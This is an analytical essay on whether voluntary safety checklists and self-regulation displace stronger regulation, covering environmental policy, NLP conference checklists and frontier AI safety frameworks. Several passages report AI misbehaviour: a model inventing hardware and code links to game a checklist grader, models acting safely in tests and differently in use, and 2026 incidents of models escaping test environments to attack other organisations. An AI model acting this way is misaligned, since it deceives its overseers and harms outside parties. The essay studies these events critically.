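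Disclosing a measure's effect also requires knowing how large it is. Researchers had studied green defaults, so Hagmann and his co-authors could truthfully describe the effect as small. The publisher of an untested safety list could honestly say only that its effect is unknown, and saying so might not protect support for stronger rules. A publisher that hopes to prevent regulation would have little reason to say even that.

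### Voluntary action by firms

Firms that adopt voluntary rules may well be trying to prevent a law, whereas governments don't usually introduce defaults to prevent a tax. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this works on voters, activists and government officials, who often press for environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

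Malhotra (2019) describes the design in a summary for Stanford's business school. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Then they described a voluntary scheme and asked again. The schemes varied in depth (companies promised packaging with either 30% or 70% recycled content) and in breadth (either half of the companies or all of them joined).

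The number of companies that joined a scheme mattered more than how demanding it was. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when all companies joined a demanding scheme and to 16% when they all joined an undemanding one. The undemanding scheme therefore produced a drop of 52 percentage points, about four-fifths of the 64-point drop under the demanding one.

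The number of companies that join a scheme is a poor measure of its results. Suppose all companies are the same size and those outside the scheme use no recycled plastic. A scheme that requires 30% recycled content and that every company joins gives 30% across the industry. One that requires 70% and that half of them join gives 35%. The second scheme does slightly more for the environment, but the industry would gain more politically from the first. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and wants outside bodies to audit what companies do and report it to the public.

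People's answers also have a more charitable explanation. A law has to cover everyone, so a scheme that covers everyone is a closer substitute for it, while a scheme that leaves out half the industry may leave out the worst half. Asking the same people twice may also inflate the change in their answers, because they can guess that the new information is supposed to affect them. But this effect would apply to every version of the scheme, so it doesn't easily explain why breadth mattered more than depth.

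Replacing a law with a voluntary scheme is not always a loss, either. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that self-regulation can be cheaper to run, although its benefits may be smaller than those of a law and depend on firms making a genuine effort. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models regulators, firms and activists together and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. In the net-effect formula, the loss from displacement is very small when the scheme is nearly as good as the law it replaces.

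Dana and Nadler also found the opposite effect. Their two studies suggest that when companies announce a change, such as a switch to cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, public support for a law requiring the same practice can increase. One explanation they considered is that a company's action prompts people to see the issue as one that needs regulation.

These results may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, because the laws were different. In the packaging example, the law went far beyond the voluntary scheme, banning plastic altogether while companies offered only some recycled content. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies were already doing. Once companies have shown that a practice is affordable, a law requiring it looks less drastic. If this is right, and if findings about eggs and packaging carry over to AI, the effect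 of voluntary commitments by AI companies would depend on whether a proposed law copies the commitments or goes beyond them.

### Responsible Care

The harm from displacement depends on how well the voluntary scheme works. The best-known test of an industry-wide scheme comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies faced demands for tighter control. The US industry's trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. All members of the association had to commit to it, but they faced no explicit penalties for failing to follow the codes.

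In a 2000 study of Responsible Care, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic releases that US factories must report to the government to compare each factory's pollution with the level expected for its size and industry. They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

Companies did not join at random, so the study does not show that the programme slowed their progress. Members were often large and well known, and their factories and problems may have differed from those of the small firms outside the association. Emission figures also don't measure anything the programme did for emergency planning, which mattered a great deal after Bhopal. The study is stronger evidence that joining did not guarantee progress. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to maintain effective self-regulation without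 explicit sanctions.

Responsible Care looks much like the broad but undemanding scheme in the packaging experiment. Every member of the association joined, and a politician who took this as a sign that pollution was under control would have been misled. But King and Lenox measured pollution, not political support, so their study can't show that the programme prevented any regulation. The programme didn't prevent all regulation, since Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act's controls on toxic emissions in 1990.

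### Surveys that found no displacement

In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in Iran and Australia. About 300 Iranians and 300 Australian students each rated ten climate measures. Some rated eight lifestyle changes and two government policies, some rated two lifestyle changes and eight policies, and others rated five of each. In a further experiment, about 625 Australian adults rated eight lifestyle changes, rated eight government policies, or took a science quiz. These measures all concerned energy, because the researchers thought displacement was most likely when both kinds of measure addressed the same problem.

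Seeing more lifestyle measures did not significantly change the Australian adults' support for government policy, how responsible they held the government, or how much they thought society needed to change. They mistakenly rated the lifestyle measures as just as effective as the government policies. Under the explanation Hagmann and his co-authors favour, that mistake should have made the lifestyle measures more likely to displace support for government policy.

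The experiment with Australian adults had about 208 people in each group, which gave it roughly an 86% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in the carbon-tax experiments. The experiments with the Iranian and student samples each had only a little over a 50% chance, so their results are weaker evidence of no effect.

But Ghasemi and colleagues' participants read about lifestyle changes and later answered questions about government policy. They were not offered a lifestyle measure as an alternative to a tax, whereas people in the carbon-tax experiments decided on both policies at almost the same moment. Displacement may require a real choice between two remedies, like the one a parliament faces, and reading about one of them in a newspaper may not be enough. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans to think that more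 of one measure must mean less of the other.

The earlier research they review is just as mixed. In a Japanese experiment by Werfel, completing a checklist of energy-saving actions made people less willing to support a higher carbon tax. Raimi adds that the effect was strongest among people who thought voluntary savings had made enough progress. In an experiment by Sparkman and colleagues, recalling past green actions at first reduced people's support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when they also considered how those actions fitted their values. Lacroix and colleagues found that people who acted in environmentally friendly ways were no less supportive of policy or collective action, though they may have been more committed to begin with.

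The evidence also conflicts on whether a measure is more likely to displace similar measures or different ones. Raimi advises campaigners to promote behaviour that resembles the policy they want, because displacement is less likely between similar actions. She cites a meta-analysis in which asking people to take one green action made them much more likely to intend a very similar one, such as buying efficient appliances after buying efficient light bulbs. But promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. In the carbon-tax experiments, however, the related default reduced support for the tax, while the unrelated one had no effect.

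The most likely explanation is that "similar" covers two different relationships. Someone who buys efficient bulbs has no reason to think they no longer need an efficient fridge. But a green default and a carbon tax are competing ways for the government to cut emissions, so adopting one can make the other seem less urgent. Raimi acknowledges that most research compares one behaviour with another, not behaviours with policies. A voluntary safety list and a compulsory inspection are more like the default and the tax, because both are meant to address the same harm.

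### Individual and systemic remedies

Since 2022 this question has been part of a wider dispute among behavioural scientists. Loewenstein, who worked on the carbon-tax experiments, and Nick Chater distinguish policies that try to change how individuals behave from policies that change the rules they live under. They argue that their field has put too much effort into the first kind, and that companies have encouraged this. Campaigns about personal carbon footprints, for example, can make climate change seem like consumers' fault.

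Five more experiments by Hagmann, Chater, Loewenstein and a colleague supported this argument in 2023. People who had read about individual remedies then proposed more individual remedies themselves, and held individuals more responsible relative to governments. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that asking people to write proposals may have caused part of this, since people tend to produce ideas like those they have just read.

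Critics of the distinction say that many policies belong on both sides of it. Rules often depend on people's cooperation, and a change in ordinary habits can show politicians that voters would accept a law. Critics also worry that presenting the two approaches as rivals could make people think they must choose between them. That is a fair warning for advocates, but money and parliamentary time are limited however anyone describes the options.

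Picard and Banerjee (2026), in *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges*, offer a way to make part of the dispute more precise. A campaign can affect later behaviour because people did what it asked, or because the campaign itself changed how they felt. They separate the two like this:

**Total side effect = (change in the behaviour the campaign targets × effect of that behaviour on the other action) + direct effect of the campaign on the other action**

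Take an invented example in which a message raises the share of diners who choose a vegetarian meal by 10 percentage points, and choosing one makes a person give £1 more to an environmental charity. That adds 10p to the average donation. If the message also irritates people enough to cut the average donation by 30p, its overall effect is to lower the average donation by 20p, even though choosing the vegetarian meal made people more generous.

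Picard and Banerjee tested such a message on 2,775 English meat-eaters. They also randomly varied how prominent the vegetarian dishes were on the menu. This changed what people ordered, and the researchers assumed it had no direct effect on donations, so they could estimate the effect of the meal separately from that of the message. People who chose a vegetarian meal because of the menu became more likely to donate. But among people who seemed to be trying to follow the social norm, the message itself reduced donations.

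The researchers used machine learning to identify that group in an exploratory analysis, the meals were hypothetical, and they measured donations rather than support for laws. The distinction is still useful for safety lists, because staff who carry out good precautions may come to want more of them, but may feel that they have already done their share if their managers pressured them into it.

### From survey answers to laws

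Applying the net-effect formula to political support requires an estimate of how much the weaker measure lowers the chance that a stronger rule passes. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions 20 times as much as a green default. The default then does more harm than good if it lowers the tax's chance of passing by more than 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percentage points. The experiments found that the share of people who support the tax fell by about 14 points on average, which is not the same as a 14-point fall in its chance of passing.

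If support fell from 70% to 55%, the tax would still win a referendum. A fall from 61% to 43%, as in another of the experiments, would defeat it. If only 45% supported the tax to begin with, it would lose anyway, and the default would at least achieve something. A gentle alternative is therefore most dangerous to a proposal with a narrow majority. Support determines the result less mechanically in a legislature, but a rule with just enough votes is vulnerable there too.

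Other pressures can easily reduce support more than the gentle alternative does. In the experiment that varied how the researchers described the tax, stressing its effect on heating and transport prices reduced support by about 26 points, three times as much as the default did. Any campaign against a carbon tax would stress those costs. Officials' answers to Malhotra and colleagues are closer to actual decisions than voters' answers are, but when officials vote on a policy, they also have to consider their party, donors and the next election.

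Studying laws directly would not necessarily give a better answer, because companies tend to regulate themselves when a law is already likely. In an invented example, industries under political pressure face a 50% chance of a new law, which a voluntary scheme reduces to 40%. Other industries face a 10% chance and adopt no schemes. If every industry under pressure adopts a scheme, laws will follow in 40% of industries with schemes and 10% of those without. Schemes will then appear to make laws more likely, even though each one reduced the chance by 10 percentage points.

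A more informative comparison would use places where companies adopted a voluntary scheme for reasons unrelated to local politics. For example, a multinational company might adopt the same voluntary standard in all its markets because one government threatened to regulate. Researchers could then compare later laws in the company's other markets with laws in similar countries where it does no business.

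## Checklists in AI research and responsible-AI teams

AI researchers have filled in thousands of checklists since 2019, when NeurIPS began to require one with every paper. Much AI research is published at conferences, so a large conference's requirement reaches a good part of the field's work. The questions are mostly about what a paper reports, such as its limitations, its computing costs or the risks of its methods. A paper can describe a danger in full without reducing it, so these checklists are some way from preventing harm. But the completed forms show how people in AI answer checklist questions, which is otherwise hard to observe.

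### What authors wrote at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second tier for work with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive tests. Software that included a language model extracted the answers, and a hand check of 2,911 items found three errors.

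The form has five general questions, such as whether the authors employed people to label data, and 18 detailed ones beneath them. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". For a detailed question, they should give the relevant section of the paper with a "yes" and an explanation with a "no".

| What the researchers counted | How they measured it | Main-track result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanations for a "no" | Explanations that were empty or had ten words or fewer | 44.9% of 2,074 explanations |
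| Contradictions | Checklists with a "no" to a general question but a "yes" to a detailed question under it | 15.5% of 1,809 checklists |
| Dismissed risks | Authors who did not report discussing any potential risks of their work | 53% of authors |

Word count is a crude test of an explanation. The paper's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of how authors explain a "no", and at eight words it would count as poor. Jinnath and Zhao accept that a short answer can be adequate. The 213 empty boxes are harder to defend, so a cautious reading is that at least a tenth of the explanations failed.

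The figure for contradictions is also uncertain, because the paper reports it inconsistently. The abstract gives 6% of all checklists, but the detailed results give 15.5% of main-track checklists (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% of those in Findings. The higher figures are better supported because the paper breaks them down by section of the form. In a typical contradiction, authors answered that they had used no data, code or models, and then that they had documented them.

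When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the paper may still be sound. The contradictions arise partly because the form lets people answer detailed questions that their general answer has ruled out. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling those questions. This would save reviewers some confusion, but it wouldn't make anyone more careful, and conferences would lose a useful sign of carelessness.

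The data don't show that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. Authors were asked whether their paper discusses potential risks, so those who had thought about risks but left them out should also answer "no". The study mentions only 223 "no" answers to this question, about 12% of the main track, which suggests that most of the 53% answered "not applicable". That could also be careless, but it is a reasonable answer for some papers, such as one on a slightly better way to parse grammar. Jinnath and Zhao also stress that 17.1% of the authors who answered "no" left the explanation empty, which is 38 papers if the 223 cases are the right base.

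A "yes" doesn't guarantee much either. Some authors who claimed to discuss risks cited a section that covered only the technical limits of their method. Jinnath and Zhao didn't measure how often this happened, but they linked most of the answers to the cited sections, so someone could now check.

They also found that authors answered "yes" far less often to questions about data labelers and experiment participants than to questions about computing and code. They read this as a sign that ethics is an afterthought. But a team with no labelers or participants has no pay or consent to report, so much of the gap may only reflect the kind of research people do.

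Every paper needed a checklist, so the study had no comparison group to show whether authors would have thought less about risks without a checklist. It covered only one year's accepted papers and didn't measure harm. It is evidence about whether people do what a checklist asks, and many put little effort into theirs.

### Why "yes" answers go with acceptance

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examines an earlier checklist, which asked whether a paper gave the details needed to repeat its experiments. It analyzes the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, including rejected papers. Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted.

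The checklist did not necessarily improve anyone's chances of acceptance. All authors had to complete it, and a "yes" meant only that the paper contained a certain detail. A team with time and experience will tend to run thorough experiments and report them fully, and reviewers would probably prefer its paper even without the checklist.

The 664 submissions that answered "yes" to every question had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. This is the best evidence that the ticks themselves did not win reviewers over, since these submissions should otherwise have done best. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked "yes" just to get through the form, and that reviewers judged the paper instead of the answers. The form may still have had some influence, since reviewers could see it and 77% of those asked found it at least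 somewhat useful.

To see whether the checklist changed what authors put in their papers, Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, which predated the checklist. Eight of the ten details that could be compared had become more common. But the later figures came from authors describing their own work, while the earlier ones came from people who read the papers.

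Authors sometimes claim more on a checklist than reviewers can confirm. Magnusson and colleagues cite research by Joelle Pineau and colleagues on NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 27.7%. Nearly three in ten of the claims therefore went unconfirmed. Some reviewers may have missed the code, and some authors may have meant that they would release it later. Even so, this is a better measure of surface compliance than counting the boxes left blank, because it compares what authors ticked with what someone else could find.

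An overstatement of that size could reverse a before-after result. Suppose 40% of papers shared their code before a checklist arrived and 50% of authors claimed to do so afterwards. If those claims were true only as often as at NeurIPS, the actual later figure would be about 36% (50 × 27.7 ÷ 38.8), and sharing would have fallen. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably overestimate the later rates, and they describe the improvement as possible. They also found that answers hardly changed over the four conferences, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

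Authors have limited reason to do more than complete the form. NeurIPS rejects a paper without a checklist before review, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the instructions reprinted in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026). The rule is defensible because punishing an honest "no" would encourage a false "yes", but it means the conference enforces completing the checklist more strictly than following the practices on it. In the data Magnusson and colleagues studied, the conferences accepted 28.9% of submissions that presented new data without sharing it or describing how it was collected, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

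The forms may also take time from better checks. If each of the 13,655 submissions originally made to the four conferences took half an hour, authors spent about 6,800 hours on them. Most of those hours would otherwise have gone to ordinary research or writing, so the forms displaced little safety work. Reviewers' time matters more, because some reviewers can inspect the code. In a survey at ICML, another AI conference, 18.3% of reviewers said they had been able to look at a paper's code and found it useful. The checklist displaces this stronger check if a reviewer reads the form and skips the code, but makes it possible if the form leads authors to provide code they would otherwise have left out. Neither study measured how reviewers divided their time.

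### A checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

NeurIPS has also tried giving authors feedback on the form so that they take it more seriously. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The assistant took each paper and the authors' answers to the 15 checklist questions as input, and flagged for the authors which answers needed improvement. Reviewers did not see the results.

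Authors who volunteered made 234 submissions, some of them repeats. The assistant recommended improvements to at least eight of the 15 answers on every submission, and to 12 or more on over half of them. Of the 63 people who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes, although they had expected more from it. The most common complaint was inaccuracy. For instance, its feedback to one author requested details of how an experiment was set up, when the paper described only a thought experiment.

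Many of the planned changes were to the checklist answers. Authors described specific revisions in 35 survey responses. In 14 they planned to write better explanations on the checklist, in only six to add detail about experiments, data or computing, and in two to correct a wrong answer.

The repeat submissions show a similar pattern. In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper to the assistant twice, and in 39 of them they rewrote at least one explanation. More than half of the rewritten explanations at least doubled in length. In 22 cases the authors changed an answer. Three of those changes were from "no" to "yes" on whether they reported error bars, which may reflect extra analysis. But Goldberg and colleagues compared only the two checklists, not the two versions of each paper, so they can't show how often the longer explanations described better work.

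The researchers do not claim that the assistant caused these changes. There was no control group, and authors usually revise their papers before a deadline anyway. Volunteers may also have been keener to improve their checklists than most authors. They call for randomised experiments to test the assistant's effect.

The researchers also tested whether authors could cheat. They gave the checklists to another language model and told it to rewrite the explanations using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. After three attempts, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the model had invented computer hardware that the paper didn't mention, or made up a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted these inventions.

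GPT-4 is an old model now, and a newer one that could open links would catch a fake address, but anyone trying to cheat would have a newer model too. If an AI company had a language model mark its teams' safety forms, better-written answers could likewise raise the scores without any change to the products, unless the model could inspect the systems that the forms described.

### Fairness checklists and other tools for company teams

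Companies don't usually publish their completed checklists, so research on their use relies heavily on interviews and design studies. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI systems. They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of people already pushing for fairness.

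Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners needed from a checklist and what might go wrong with it, but did not test whether teams that used one built fairer products. Practitioners feared that teams would misuse a checklist that didn't fit their needs, and thought that its success would depend on the organisation's culture. A team under pressure to release a product could tick a question about who might be harmed without looking for the answer. In English intensive care units, the central-line checklist was similarly of little use to a junior doctor whose consultant ignored it.

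Madaio also co-wrote the 2024 review by Berman and colleagues, which found that tests of responsible-AI tools mostly looked at ease of use. They narrowed 243 possible tools to 27, including software, workshop guides and templates for documenting data. Most of the tools concern fairness, transparency and similar matters, not the severe risks that developers of the most capable models cover in their published frontier safety frameworks.

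Evaluations usually asked individuals to try a tool or talk about it in a laboratory. Teams build AI products together over months, so a successful session with one person reveals little about what a team would do. In three of the 37 publications, a tool's developers reported on their own experience of using it. For seven of the tools, the review found no evidence of adoption.

Researchers also tended to ask whether a tool fitted the way people already worked. This is sensible if the aim is adoption, but the tools are supposed to change how people work. A checklist that asks for nothing new would do well in such a test and achieve nothing, while one that made a team delay a release to investigate a problem might do badly because testers would find it disruptive.

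Berman and colleagues see practical reasons for the lack of better tests. Developers of these tools have little money, the software keeps changing during a study, and people disagree about how to measure outcomes such as fairness. But schools change during studies too, and the US education department has still collected evidence on which teaching methods work. Teaching is easier to study in one respect, because people agree more readily on test scores than on measures of fairness.

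The review can't give a reliable percentage for the whole field because the reviewers chose the 27 tools for variety, searched in late 2022 and used only public documents. A company may have run better tests and never published them, but other companies deciding whether to adopt a tool can't use that evidence. The reviewers were employed in industry and had worked on similar tools, so they had no obvious reason to make the evidence look weak.

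### A recommended checklist for downstream developers

Many AI products come from downstream developers, who build software on models that others have trained. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reported incidents. The researchers recommend that policymakers create an "evolving checklist" of specific safety actions for each stage of development. They think it would especially help small companies and open-source projects, which often have few rules of their own. They did not write or test such a checklist.

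The interviews do suggest a gap that a checklist could fill. Few developers began by working out what could go wrong, and some said their companies' rules were too vague to follow. One rule prohibited "untrusted" software libraries without defining the term, so the developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. A list of approved libraries would have helped them.

Developers in Gao and colleagues' study said they frequently tested their models for safety, yet more than half of the reported incidents involved unreliable models. Gao and colleagues question how effective the testing is, and some developers told them they only tried a few random examples. Those developers could honestly tick a box that said "test the model for safety". The comparison with incidents is loose, because the people in the study hadn't necessarily built the systems that failed. Still, the findings suggest that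 a useful checklist item would have to specify what to test and what counts as a pass.

A checklist would also need staff time, and 83% of those surveyed agreed that a lack of people made safety work difficult. In a large company, most of the hours spent on a long form might come from ordinary programming. In a small one, the person who fills it in may be the only one who does any safety testing, so the form would be much more likely to displace that testing. Gao and colleagues also suggest using the list as a basis for automated safety certificates. That would give companies a stronger reason to use it, but also to produce good answers without doing the work.

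A 2022 experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, which has been cited in support of a checklist, offers little evidence for one. Software developers reviewed code that contained security flaws. Asking them to focus on security made them much more likely to find the flaws, but also giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. The task was narrower than making an AI product safe, and a checklist might help more with steps that people forget over a long project. But if the result carries over, a manager who asks a team to look for a particular danger may get most of the benefit without a checklist.

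## Safety-practice lists for frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, researchers, governments and the developers themselves have written lists of best practices for these companies, and the lists largely overlap. A typical list includes testing each model for dangerous abilities before release, inviting outsiders to audit it, and guarding it against theft. Nobody seems to have measured whether a company that follows such a list causes less harm.

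### What the experts were asked

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports the first large survey on the subject, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, ran in spring 2023. The group asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, an average of 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices tied for the highest agreement, at 98%, including outside audits, tests for dangerous abilities, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

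Agreement this broad doesn't help a company decide what to do first. The experts rated their agreement with each practice separately and never had to choose between practices, so they could endorse everything. The security professionals' ratings of online advice had much the same problem. The AI experts also spent a median of only 11 minutes on the questionnaire, or about 15 seconds per rating, which is long enough to give an opinion but not to weigh evidence.

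Company staff supported the statements most strongly, even though they would have to do the work. On a scale from -2 to 2, their average was 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. A likely reason is that Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do. Support was weakest, at 0.4, for notifying other companies.

In the simple process Schuett and colleagues describe, companies try things out, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. No step requires anyone to check whether the practice reduces harm.

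The UK government published its own list, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, on 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The list has 42 practices in nine categories, such as security controls, preventing misuse, and sharing information with governments. Some practices, such as inviting outsiders to assess training data, are specific enough to check, but others, such as conducting research to advance AI safety, are very loose.

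A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. This survey is more useful for setting priorities because the experts also picked the ten measures they would combine. Three measures did best: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 40% of the experts included each of these in their ten.

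The ratings also varied by risk. Between 51% and 84% of experts thought filtering a model's inputs and outputs would work, depending on which of the four risks they considered. A generic list gives such a measure a single entry for all risks, so a company worried about only one risk could easily misjudge the measure's value.

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would supervise them. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing measures in theory, but they exclude surface compliance, which was the problem with the safety cards on the Australian building site. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, so few of them could say from experience how companies would respond.

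The agreement between these lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists were not compiled independently. Uuk and colleagues drew their 27 measures partly from the UK list, the 2023 survey and the companies' own policies, and one of their criteria for choosing a measure was that experts had already recommended it.

The experts may be right, and it would be surprising if outside audits were useless. But security professionals still favoured regular password changes years after the evidence had turned against them, and Uuk and colleagues themselves ask for empirical tests of the measures.

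Testing before release ranks near the top in both surveys, but there is reason to doubt how well it works. According to Sharma in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that reliable tests have become harder to run as models have grown more capable, and that a model may behave safely in a test and differently in use. A company could therefore test faithfully every year and get less protection each time.

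### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of the leading companies have turned these ideas into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

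The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If tests show that a model can do this, the company must delay release until it has made sure that ordinary users can't easily get such help from it. This is better designed than most items on a generic list because the precaution depends on what the particular model can do.

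A company's promise to act when a model reaches a dangerous ability works only if the company detects the ability in time and keeps the promise. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that companies haven't rigorously justified the numbers they use as thresholds, and that nothing holds them to account if they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

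According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), independent reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies can argue that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on, but a commitment is much weaker than it first appears if the company can rewrite it as the threshold approaches.

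METR compares what developers' safety frameworks contain, such as whether they set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The comparison is useful to a company writing its first framework, but it can't show whether anyone follows the frameworks.

### How a score can rise while the risk stays the same

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the safety policies of six companies against the UK government's 42 practices. A policy got two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it did not meet. Anthropic scored 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

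These scores rate the companies' documents. Amazon scored lower partly because its answer was short. Anthropic seems to have misread a question about training data as one about its users' data, so rereading the question could have raised its score without any change to how it handled data. Every practice also carried the same weight, so conducting safety research counted as much as preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. All six companies met the research practice, which the team thought was probably too vague, and none met the withdrawal practice.

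The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside reviewers considered 37 indicators in six domains, and each graded every company in the domains that reviewer covered. A company's overall score is the average of its domain grades. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it left the grading to the reviewers.

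| Company | Points for the UK's practices, 2023 | Index score, 2026 (A = 4.0, F = 0) | Published framework | Returned the index's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 48% | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.87 | No | No |
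| xAI | Not scored | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 | No | No |

The last column is also one of the 37 indicators. A company gets credit for returning the institute's own 35-question survey, and the five that did so are the top five in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud finished 0.01 points behind Z.ai. Reviewers chose their own weights, but if they weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, and returning the survey raised Alibaba's grade on this one from an F to an A, its grade for the domain would rise by 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 and its overall score by 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. It would then overtake Z.ai without any change to its models, tests or safeguards.

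The credit is partly justified, because outsiders can't judge a company that tells them nothing, and the answers might reveal good or bad practices that move other grades. But the indicator measures how open a company is with its graders. It would be a mistake for a politician to read the overall score as a measure of danger, or for a company to treat it as a target.

Signing safety commitments has a similar effect. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework to grade, but the Future of Life Institute reports that they gained credit in that domain for signing such commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. The gain was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F.

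The institute does assess results in one domain, current harms, mostly through standard tests of how models respond to harmful requests. It treats these tests as a minimum because they miss problems such as users who come to rely on a chatbot and then harm themselves. It also concedes that it can't verify the companies' claims, and that it can't assess how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this information.

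### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, companies with published frameworks disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, says that Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed escapes. In each case the company hadn't known what its model was doing.

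These four companies hold the top four places in the index. They also build some of the most capable models and test them hardest, and a company that looks for escapes will find more of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that safety frameworks cause accidents. In an invented example, four companies with frameworks each run 1,000 risky tests, and a model escapes in 0.2% of them, for a total of eight escapes. Five companies without frameworks each run 100 such tests, and a model escapes in 0.8% of them, for a total of four. The first group has twice as many escapes, although its escape rate per test is a quarter of the second group's.

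The incidents also don't show that the frameworks failed. Nobody knows how many escapes would have happened without them, and they were written mainly for other dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to reduce the risk from a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before releasing it. At the next level, "Critical", the same condition also applied to development. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before release was being considered.

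But the details show a weakness of broad items. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to the New York Times report, two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could be released on time. A company in this position could honestly have answered "yes" to "Do you monitor your models?" A useful item would have to list the activities that need monitoring and identify who checks the alerts.

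If this account is right, a release date took priority over safety work. There is no sign that filling in checklists or writing frameworks took time away from that work. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes security reports seriously but needs to move faster.

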